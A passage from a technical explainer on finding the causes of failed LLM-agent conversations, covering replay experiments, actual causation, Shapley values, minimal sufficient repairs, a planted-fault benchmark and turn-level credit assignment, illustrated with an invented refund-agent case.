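Most of the decline came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by its 90th percentile score on a task, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the task on a good run, but much less consistently. A team investigating a failed conversation is therefore often looking at one bad run of a task on which the model's scores vary widely.

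Later work found smaller declines. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, in which the models answered questions with the help of a document search. Answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%. The tasks were different, so the smaller numbers can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

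Laban and colleagues noticed that models often proposed a solution too early, filled in missing information with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answer. The agent in the invented refund case similarly promises a refund before it has a delivery date. But finding early answers in bad conversations does not show that they made later answers worse. Testing that required replaying the conversations without the early answers.

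### Replacing the agent's own words

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models and the same kind of gradually revealed tasks. Recent models still did worse when the task was revealed gradually. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.137 lower than when it received the whole task at once, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.193 lower.

The researchers kept the user's recorded messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft may well be useful. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into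 successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Scores might have risen because the replacements shortened the history. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each replacement was about as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so length was probably not the reason.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. For each reply except the last, they substituted "Acknowledged.", sent the user's later messages again as recorded, and let the model write new replies to them.

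In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the result. In 100 of those, replacements at two or more turns each improved it. An investigator who stopped at the first successful edit in those 100 would have missed at least one other turn that seemed to explain the failure equally well. Ma and colleagues also found failures that any of several edits could repair.

How close a reply was to the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so an investigator could not have used a reply's position to guess which one to replace either.

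The 63.7% is easy to overinterpret, though. It compares new runs with recorded failures, which the researchers had selected because they went badly. Each conversation also got about six attempts. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of doing better by luck, 62% of the conversations would show at least one improvement.

Li and colleagues addressed this with unedited replays, but only for 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. In 219 comparisons, replacing a reply gave a better result than an unedited replay 57 times, the same result 127 times and a worse one 35 times. Chance alone should produce about as many better results as worse ones, so the excess of 22 better results, or 10% of the comparisons, is a fairer guide to the effect than the 63.7%. The average gain was 0.085, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Replies did affect later answers, but replacing one usually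 made no difference.

Replacing the whole history in the same 40 conversations raised scores by 0.358 over unedited replays. This gain is consistent with the harm often being spread over several replies, but it does not prove it, because the single-reply average includes many replies that did not matter.

Even the largest effects did not always repeat. The researchers took 60 conversations, picked the replacement with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more at temperature 0. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the replacement helped, hurt or changed nothing. A team that finds one influential turn should therefore rerun the test before acting on the result.

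Li and colleagues also examined the internal states of Qwen3-14B. Replacements that helped tended to change the model's later states more than replacements that made no difference, but no single internal measurement identified the influential replies across all types of task. Rerunning the conversation is therefore the more dependable test for now.

### Where a replay departs from the original

**The recorded customer does not adapt.** In the refund case, a better prompt might lead the agent to ask for the delivery date, but the recorded customer would still write "go ahead." A real customer might have settled the matter by giving the date, or might have insisted that it was "about a month." The measured failure rate could therefore be too high or too low. A team can have a language model play the customer, as Laban and colleagues did, but this adds another source of variation, and the team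 must decide what the simulated customer knows. A simpler option is to score only the agent's next reply, before the customer has to respond.

A hosted model's responses vary even when the team tries to prevent it. Laban and colleagues found a gap of around 30 points between good and bad runs of multi-turn tasks with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Shah attributes such variation to hardware rounding and to providers processing many customers' requests together, and notes that some recent models may not accept a temperature setting at all. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical random seeds to a hosted model, and none of four responses matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. A team using a hosted model should therefore plan on many replays, alternating edited and unedited ones so that an unannounced change to the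 model affects both equally.

**Saved states can be incomplete.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, but the saved file omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Once the researchers restored the position too, every copy matched the original run. The experiment shows how comparing copies only with one another can mislead, but not how often the problem would alter a diagnosis, because none of the differences changed the final grade and the experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model.

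The refund shop could make a similar mistake with its order database. If the record has been corrected since the failure and the agent looks up the order again during a replay, it will receive the true delivery date. The shop would then be testing the corrected record along with the change it meant to test. It should make the lookup return the old record in every replay, unless the record is the suspected cause.

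Replays need even more care when the agent's tools act on the world. With the live refund tool, the 60 failures among the unedited replays would cost the shop $14,400. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. A simulated tool has to return what the real one would have returned, including errors. The team also has to keep the conversation history consistent with the world. If it deletes a refund from the conversation but leaves the payment in the order record, the agent faces a situation no customer could have produced.

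**The replacement text may itself reduce failures.** Replacing a wrong statement with "Acknowledged." removes the error, but it may also lead the model to answer afresh. A forced question about the delivery date removes the promise and also reminds the agent of the policy. The shop can test for such effects with a placebo, such as replacing the prompt line with a harmless sentence of the same length about punctuation. If failures stay near 60 in 100, deleting the line probably helped for some reason other than removing the instruction. If they fall to about 30, the instruction itself is the likelier cause.

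Either way, the shop still has to explain the 30 refunds that still occur without the line. Testing the old record and the missing approval check one at a time may not be enough, because their effects may depend on each other.

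## Measuring causes that act together

When a team repairs two flaws separately, each can appear responsible for most of a failure. In other cases, both can appear harmless, even though repairing them together would prevent nearly every failure. To distinguish these cases, the team also has to replay the conversation with both flaws repaired.

### Repairing one factor at a time

In the invented refund case, suppose the shop replays the conversation in four versions. The prompt either includes or omits the line "When in doubt, favour the customer", and the order lookup returns either the old record or a current one. The refund tool has no approval check in any version. The table shows how often the agent wrongly pays in each version, using invented rates.

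| | Old record | Current record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt line present | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Prompt line deleted | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Deleting the line lowers the failure rate by 0.30, updating the record lowers it by 0.35, and doing both lowers it by 0.55. The separate effects sum to 0.65, which would bring the rate to an impossible −0.05. The sum is too large because it double-counts the replays that either repair alone would have fixed.

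The effect of a repair therefore depends on what the shop has already fixed. Deleting the line prevents 30 refunds in 100 while the record is old, but only 20 once the record is current. Two engineers who made the repairs in opposite orders would correctly report different effects for the prompt repair.

Testing one factor at a time gives badly misleading results in two variants of the invented case. In the joint-cause version, the agent issues a refund only if the record leaves it unsure and the prompt includes an instruction for unsure cases. In the overdetermined version, the agent reads the prompt line as permission to refund anyone and also assumes that any order without a delivery date is recent, and either mistake is enough to produce the refund.

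| Version | No repair | Prompt only | Record only | Both | Sum of single effects | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Joint causes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Overdetermined | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |

When a failure requires both a prompt problem and a record problem, an engineer who tests only the prompt can show that it explains almost all of the failures, and a colleague who tests only the record can show the same for the record. When the failure is overdetermined, meaning either problem alone would cause it, both tests find no effect, and the team may rule out the two factors that matter and look for another.

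Some diagnosis methods name a single cause even when several act together. *DCFA* (2026), which covers teams of agents, targets the one step whose correction would make the run succeed. If no such step exists, it targets the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. But in an overdetermined failure, correcting any one step may not reduce the failure at all, so this rule can't distinguish between the steps.

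Real agents show this kind of dependence too. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) tested changes to agents in combination and found that the value of a change depended on which failure the rest of the configuration left unfixed. Even so, the researchers gave each failed run one primary label, for its earliest decisive error.

### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define causes in a way that copes with such cases. The best-known attempt is by Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

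1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. It is possible to set some other variables to chosen values so that the outcome depends on the event. Those settings, in whole or in part, must not prevent the outcome while the event still happens.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may cause a fire, but "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

In their example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, the fire spreads only if both matches burn, so each match is a but-for cause. In the other, either match alone would burn down the forest, so neither passes the but-for test. But if we imagine that the second arsonist never lit a match, the fire depends on the first match. The first match is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

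This gives a sensible answer where the but-for test gives none. Its drawback for planning repairs is that it counts each match as a cause in both forests, although stopping one arsonist would save only one forest.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this stricter rule, each match is still a cause in the forest that needs two matches to burn. In the forest that needs only one, the cause is the pair of matches, and each match is only part of it. In the overdetermined refund, the cause is the prompt line together with the old record, and the shop has to repair both.

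Causes and repairs don't always match this neatly. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw is a cause of the bottle breaking and Billy's is not, although his rock would have broken it a moment later. The same can happen in the earlier gift card example if the prompt and a help-centre article contain the same mistake. If the agent answers from the prompt without opening the article, the article isn't a cause of the wrong answer. But if the team deletes the mistake only from the prompt, the agent may open the article and give the same wrong answer, so the team has to correct both.

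The main philosophical objection to these definitions is that two situations can have the same equations and still seem to deserve different verdicts. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it. The drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This has the same form as the case where either of two matches would burn down a forest. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, and Halpern's stricter version counts it as part of a cause, but most people would say the antidote did nothing.

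*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) accepts that, because of such cases, any definition must use more than the equations. One proposal is to add information about which events are normal and which, like poisoning coffee, are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, critics doubt that any single notion of normality could give clear answers. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that the problem comes from models that leave out too much.

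If a shop adds an approval check and sees no wrong refunds that week, it may credit the check, even if no ineligible customer asked for a refund. To judge whether the check worked, the shop needs to know whether there were any wrong refunds for it to stop.

Halpern and Pearl also acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. If a model of a fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen can't be a cause of the fire. They consider this a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model is better. The same limit applies to the refund table. The approval check was missing in every replay, so we can't tell from the numbers whether its absence mattered.

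### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend this definition by giving each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Something that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 6–5. Each vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

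Accounts based on such equations mostly assume that the same conditions always produce the same outcome, but the agent pays the refund in only some of the replays. Suppose, then, that the shop counts the failure as prevented once its rate is 0.05 or lower. With joint causes, each factor has a degree of 1, because repairing it alone prevents the failure. In the overdetermined version, each has a degree of 1/2, because the shop must repair both. In simple cases like these, dividing 1 by the degree gives the number of repairs required.

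Chockler and Halpern distinguish degree of responsibility from degree of blame, which depends on what a person knew. In their example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The shooter with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

A technical weakness of the measure is that it considers only the size of the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) illustrates this with three players, where players 1 and 3 can together determine the outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three get 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Similarly, if an agent's failure stopped whenever the team repaired the order record and either the prompt or a tool description, the record would score no higher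 than the prompt or the tool description.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic, philosophical objection in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They argue that causation between particular events does not come in degrees, so people who try to measure it are measuring something else, and they disagree about what. Some measure how necessary a cause was, and others measure how close it came to being sufficient. When lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen is more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire instead. But the lightning comes much closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn.

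Baron and colleagues' own paper is another example. One author had the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each contribution matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions. They see no reason to call any one measure of contribution the true degree of causation, and they recommend directly using whichever measure suits the purpose.

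This objection does not undermine the refund rates. Baron and colleagues find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. The claim that deleting the line lowers the failure rate by 0.30 over many replays is also about a general cause. It is much harder to defend the claim that the prompt was 45% of the cause of one customer's refund, yet a common way of dividing the total produces that figure.

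### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It considers every order in which the players could have joined and averages what each one adds. For the original version of the refund case, the calculation is:

| Order of repairs | Drop from the prompt repair | Drop from the record repair |
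|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then record | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Record, then prompt | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.30, which add up to the true total of 0.55. The prompt's 0.25 is 45% of it.

For any number of factors, let v(S) be the drop in the failure rate after repairing every factor in a set S. With n factors, the value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

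where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, say that much of the method's appeal comes from its being the only way to divide the total that satisfies a fairly simple set of rules. The shares must add up to the total, factors that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a factor that contributes nothing must get nothing. If two separate effects are added together, each factor's share of the combined effect must equal the sum of its shares of the two.

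Shah tested the method on an artificial process that fails only when two of its steps both go wrong. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third. They summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. That total implies each of the two steps has a 30% chance of going wrong when redrawn. Redrawing one while the other stays wrong would then lower the failure rate by 0.70, so the two single effects would add up to 1.40, more than the total. Like Shah's single-step test, this test checks the calculation but not the method's accuracy on real conversations.

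A correct division of the failure rate among causes can still fail to show how many repairs are needed. With joint causes, the first repair lowers the failure rate by 0.55 and the second has no further effect, whichever order they are made in, so each factor's average is 0.275. In the overdetermined version, the first repair has no effect and the second lowers the rate by 0.55. Each factor's average is again 0.275, but the shop now needs both repairs instead of one.

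This happens because, with two factors, the Shapley value averages the effect of a repair while the other flaw remains and its effect once the other flaw is gone. The shop needs the difference between those two effects to know how many repairs to make, but averaging removes it. Reporting the failure rate for each combination of flaws is more useful than reporting shares, and doesn't make the report longer.

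The shares are also uncertain. If the shop ran each combination 100 times, the 95% interval for the difference between the two Shapley values would run from about −0.07 to 0.17, so the shop could not tell which factor had the larger share. It also could not be sure that the effects overlap at all. The estimated overlap is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.26, and the shop would need around 540 replays of each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting an overlap of that size. But 100 replays of each are plenty to recognise the joint and overdetermined versions, where the overlap is 0.55 in one direction or the other.

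Some systems combine Shapley values with single repairs. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each agent in a team by multiplying its Shapley value by the improvement expected if that agent alone had performed normally. In an overdetermined failure, correcting one agent improves nothing, so every agent scores zero and the method loses the main advantage of using Shapley values.

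### Minimal sufficient repair

A team that wants to know what to fix can ask for the minimal sufficient repair, the smallest set of changes that together remove the failure. The search is simple:

1. List repairs that the team could actually make.
2. Choose a target failure rate.
3. Test each repair alone. If one of them meets the target, stop.
4. Otherwise test pairs, then sets of three, and so on.

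With a target of 0.10, the shop has to make both repairs in the original version, and also in the overdetermined version. With joint causes, either repair is enough, so there are two minimal repairs, and the shop can choose between them by cost and side effects.

Which repairs are enough depends on the target failure rate. If the shop could tolerate a rate of 0.30, either repair alone would be enough in the original version. The team should agree on a target before it sees the results, or it may settle for whatever its favourite edit achieves. It also needs enough replays to tell whether it has met the target. Five failures in 100 replays are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.11, so they don't quite establish that the rate is below 0.10.

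In Halpern's stricter account, the cause of an overdetermined failure is a set of factors. A minimal sufficient repair is a practical version of the same idea, but unlike Halpern's account, it does not depend on which flaw acted first. In the gift card example, the repair would include the help-centre article the agent never opened, provided the replay lets the agent open it.

### A test with planted causes

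*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) provides the best test of these methods so far. It uses simulated payment problems in which an agent has to decide what to do about an order when messages between financial systems may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. In one type of case, a customer's payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. The agent checks, finds no confirmation and closes the case, so the customer pays without receiving the goods.

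Sharma started from cases that the agent handled correctly and added faults that made it lose money, so the true causes were known. There were 545 planted episodes of four kinds:

- 169 with one harmful fault.
- 126 with two faults that did harm only together, so repairing either one was enough.
- 70 with two faults that were each sufficient alone.
- 180 in which no fault mattered and the agent lost money through its own decisions.

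Each episode also contained harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, a method that always picked the earliest faulty message as the cause scored 100%.

The table gives the share of planted episodes in which each method's first answer was a true cause. The last two columns come from a separate set of 320 episodes in which message faults caused losses.

| Method | One fault | Joint causes | Over-determined | Agent at fault | Loss removed by the repair | Replays per episode |
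|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Change the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair each message separately | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Find a minimal sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Calculate Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

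The method that could change only the agent's steps attributed every message failure to the agent, along with $114,383.40 in losses that the agent had not caused. As Sharma points out, this was inevitable, because a method with no variable for a missing message cannot identify one as the cause. The experiment adds an estimate of how much money is misattributed as a result.

Sharma built this method to represent systems such as Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and REFLECT, but did not test those systems. The comparison is slightly unfair to Shah's Causal Agent Replay, which lets a user replace a tool result by hand. But its automatic ranking of steps relies on resampling the agent's decisions, so a team that used the ranking could make the same mistake.

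One episode had seven faults and a loss of $28.00. The Shapley method assigned $14.00 to the lost payment confirmation, $14.00 to a reordered message from the bank, and nothing to the other five faults. Repairing either one of the first two would have prevented the whole loss. The method that could change only the agent's steps assigned all $28.00 to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start. Shipping then would have worked out well, but the agent had no evidence yet that the customer had paid.

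Interactions were common. Effects were not additive in 27.8% of the 320 episodes (95% interval 23.3% to 32.3%). The most extreme kind of interaction, in which no single repair helped but repairing everything did, was fairly rare, at 5.6%.

Testing faults in isolation also hid the effect of one of them. When Sharma added reordering to an otherwise clean system, it appeared to do nothing. When all the faults were present, reordering accounted for a fifth of the deliveries whose timing changed, because messages could swap places only after delays had bunched them together. A team that checks a suspected flaw by adding it to a working agent could likewise miss a cause that acts only in combination with others.

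Repairs can also make things worse. One program shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and message faults saved money on balance because a lost message sometimes kept it from shipping too soon. An old order record might similarly protect a shop if it sometimes made an agent pause. This is another reason to test combinations instead of assuming that each repair helps.

The results also support starting with single causes. Repairing one message at a time removed 82.4% of the loss and always identified a true cause when there was one fault or when two faults were joint causes. The search for a minimal set also begins with single repairs, and it needs few replays partly because it stops as soon as a repair works.

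### From fixed programs to language models

Sharma's agents were fixed programs, not language models. The same messages always produced the same actions, so one replay was enough to show what a repair would do. The experiment covered a single simulated environment, and the message faults could harm an agent only by distorting what it saw. Its percentages depend on how Sharma generated the faults, and there is no comparable estimate for customer support agents.

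Every method needs more replays with a language model because the model's outputs vary by chance. If each combination took 100 replays, the average search for a minimal repair would rise from 2.3 replays to about 230, and the Shapley calculation from 280 to about 28,000. Shah limits the number of replays by sampling orders instead of trying them all. But the software reruns a combination each time it comes up, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

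The number of combinations doubles with each additional possible repair. Three repairs give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Testing only single repairs and pairs takes at most 55 combinations for ten repairs, which is a reasonable compromise if few failures need three or more repairs. In Sharma's 320 episodes, no minimal set contained more than two messages.

Testing random combinations takes less computation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes ContextCite, a method that removes random parts of a model's input and fits a linear formula to the results. Liu and Li note that removing parts in combination can reveal that two passages duplicate or reinforce each other, which testing one passage at a time misses. But a linear formula has no term for such a pair, so the team should look at the results for the combinations as well as the fitted weights.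 If the failure nearly disappears only when two passages are both missing, those two are the obvious pair to test with more replays.

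## Using turn-by-turn credit from reinforcement learning

People who train agents also have to work out which turns led to a good or bad outcome. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but an agent often gets its only score, or reward, at the end of a run. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to that reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, all from January 2024 to July 2026. Most operators never train a model, but they can apply some of the same calculations to a failed conversation.

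### One reward for the whole run

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If run i earns the reward Rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the shop in the invented refund case trains its own agent on four runs of the conversation. Each run's reward is 1 if the agent handles the request correctly and 0 if it wrongly pays. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

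GRPO then applies each run's score to every turn in it, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. In a failed run, looking up the order and paying the refund both get −1. If a run ends well, training makes every turn in it more likely, even the agent's vague question about how long the customer has had the machine. *ProCAP* (2026) also points out that when every run in the group ends the same way, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the outcomes.

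Over many runs, some of these errors cancel out, because a harmless turn should appear in successes about as often as in failures. They don't cancel if an action is more common in failures for some reason other than causing them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one such case. Models tend to retry failed tool calls, so failed runs often contain more tool calls. Suppose each success in the four-run example contains one tool call and each failure contains three, with all calls the same length and all runs the same number of turns. The scores on tool calls total 2 × (+1) + 6 × (−1) = −4. On balance, training discourages tool calls, including those that worked. The paper proves that this total is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, even if most runs succeed.

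The researchers saw this happen when they trained a small model on maths problems. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a comparison model without tools. It kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of the calls worked. Their remedy raises the scores on tool calls just enough that their total is no longer negative, and adds two kinds of training on when and how to call tools. With this remedy, average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 3.61 percentage points higher than with whole-run credit for a model of the same size, and 4.61 points higher for a smaller one.

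An investigator can make the same mistake by counting which actions are most common in failed conversations. A support agent may repeat a lookup or apologise more often in those conversations because something has already gone wrong.

### Credit for each turn

Turn-level methods mostly try to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. If V(s) is the expected reward in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a there, then

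A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

When the reward is always 0 or 1, the expected reward is the chance of success.

The simplest approach is to reward individual turns as well as the outcome. Wei and colleagues trained an agent that searched Wikipedia in its first turn and answered a trivia question in its second. Besides the reward for a correct answer, they gave rewards based on what happened when the agent called the search tool. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the correct one.

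| Rewards used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 |
| Search and answer rewards, added into one score for the run | 0.335 |
| Search and answer rewards, applied turn by turn | 0.501 |

It isn't fair to compare the zero with the other rows, because the agents in those rows also learned from extra information about their searches. The last two rows use the same rewards but apply them differently in training, so the gain from 0.335 to 0.501 is better evidence for turn-level credit. But the experiment had only two turns. This version of the method samples several alternatives at each turn, and with four per turn, an eight-turn conversation would take 4⁷ = 16,384 runs. Someone also has to define a good turn in advance.

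Using a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the conversation so far, avoids that decision. If the critic's prediction falls after a turn, that turn gets negative credit. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to make one prediction before each turn and another before each word or word fragment within it. Agents trained this way completed 95.5% of household tasks in a text simulation and 76.0% of tasks on a simulated shopping site, more than agents trained with GRPO or any other method compared. These results don't isolate the benefit of turn-level credit, because some of the success comes from assigning credit within turns. The researchers also ran each trained model three times instead of repeating the training, so the results leave out an important source of variation, the differences between training runs.

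During training, a critic can have information that the agent lacks. Chenchen Zhang describes SWEET-RL, a method from Meta whose critic can use the correct answer and the rest of the run. In the invented refund case, a critic given the fact that the machine had arrived 41 days ago could immediately mark the promise as a mistake. It could also penalise the agent for lacking information it had no way to get. Chenchen Zhang therefore distinguishes between bad decisions, gaps in information, and sensible but unsuccessful attempts to gather information. Most current methods do not make these distinctions. An investigator who has already read the delivery date also risks blaming the agent for lacking information it could not get.

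The most direct approach is to return to the same point in a run, take a different action and compare the outcomes. But chance also makes the two runs differ after that point. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this difference by reusing the random numbers with which the model chose its later words. Its agents search a fixed collection of documents, so the same search always returns the same results. If the changed action makes little difference, the two runs usually continue with identical wording and end the same way. Reusing the random numbers instead of drawing new ones lowered the rate at which an action received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

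On seven sets of questions, the method raised average accuracy over GRPO from 37.4% to 42.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 46.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It generated 1.7 times as much text in training, but GRPO with twice its usual amount of text still trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence for finer credit, but its conditions are unusually favourable because customers don't respond identically each time and an operator who uses a hosted model usually can't control its random numbers.

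### The refund, turn by turn

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the credit for part of a run by continuing the run many times from the start and from the end of that part, then taking the difference between the two success rates. The shop in the invented refund case can do the same with simulated tools, and it already has some of the success rates. The agent avoids the wrong refund in 40% of replays with the old order record and in 75% with a current one.

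Suppose one lookup in five returns an out-of-date record, and every run begins with the same messages and the same lookup. The chance of success at the start is then

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.68.

Suppose also that the shop replays the conversation from just after the agent says the customer qualifies, and only 10% of those replays avoid the refund. The whole calculation, with invented rates, looks like this:

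| Point in the conversation | Chance of success | Loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.68 | | |
| The lookup returns an out-of-date record | 0.40 | 0.28 | Tool's answer |
| The agent says the customer qualifies | 0.10 | 0.30 | Agent's choice |
| The agent calls the refund tool | 0 | 0.10 | Agent's choice |

The refund call accounts for the smallest loss, because the conversation had almost certainly failed by then.

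Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, provide the theory for separating the agent's part from the tool's. They begin with two people who each pick lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars, but their choices were equally good, so the difference is luck. To deal with longer sequences, they treat the environment's random responses as the moves of an imaginary second player and calculate an advantage for those moves too. The outcome of any run then equals the average outcome from the start, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of the environment's responses (luck). For the refund, this gives

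0 = 0.68 − 0.40 − 0.28.

The agent's two choices account for 0.40 of the loss and the lookup's answer for 0.28. The lookup's answer is "luck" only in the sense that the agent did not choose the record, and the shop's database team could have prevented it.

Small differences between these losses could be due to chance. With 100 replays of each kind, the promise's loss exceeds the record's by 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.21 even if the shop knows exactly how often records are out of date. The shop has good evidence that both the promise and the record mattered, but none about which mattered more.

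### Conditions that never vary

The table includes neither the prompt line "When in doubt, favour the customer" nor the missing approval check. Both are the same in every run, so their effects are already part of the 0.68 chance of success from which the accounting starts. The accounting can therefore show how a run with that chance of success ended in failure, but not why the chance was only 0.68.

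The earlier replays show how much this leaves out. Without the prompt line, the agent succeeds in 70% of replays with the old record and 95% with a current one. The chance of success at the start becomes

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90.

Deleting a line assigned no loss in the table would therefore raise the success rate by 22 percentage points. An approval check that caught every ineligible refund would raise it to 100%.

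The same thing happens with faults that are merely common. If every lookup returned an old record, the chance of success would be 0.40 from the start, and the loss assigned to the record would fall from 0.28 to zero. The record would be just as misleading, but the calculation counts only departures from the average.

Turn-by-turn credit can hide an agent's bad habits in the same way. Suppose the agent promised a refund every time it saw an old record. The chance of success would start at 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.62, fall to 0.10 when the record arrived, and stay there after the promise. The record's loss would be 0.52 and the promise's would be zero. The tool therefore appears more at fault when the agent makes this mistake more consistently.

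Turn-by-turn credit errs in the opposite direction from blaming the prompt alone, because a team that only compares turns under one prompt will never find fault with that prompt. The team can correct this by replaying the conversation with and without the line in the prompt. An approval check needs the same test. Shapley values can handle such fixed conditions, provided the team includes them among the factors it changes.

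### Average credit and the cause of one refund

The promise's loss of 0.30 is an average over many possible continuations. It means that after making the promise, this agent succeeds 30 fewer times in 100 than it usually does at that point. To call the promise a but-for cause of the one refund in the invented case, the shop would need to know how the same run would have ended with a different reply and the same luck afterwards. The agent might have paid anyway because of a chance choice of words two steps later. The promise would then have made no difference to this customer, even though it lowers the agent's success rate on average.

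Surio and colleagues draw this distinction for training. Replays with fresh randomness estimate the average effect of a choice, while replays with the original randomness come closer to estimating its effect in that particular run. The average is usually more useful for reducing future refunds, since the shop cannot expect the same randomness again.

Both quantities depend on which alternative the promise is compared with. The 0.30 is the loss relative to the agent's usual mixture of replies. The loss might be much larger relative to always asking for the delivery date. An investigator who reports a turn's credit should say what the agent would have done instead.

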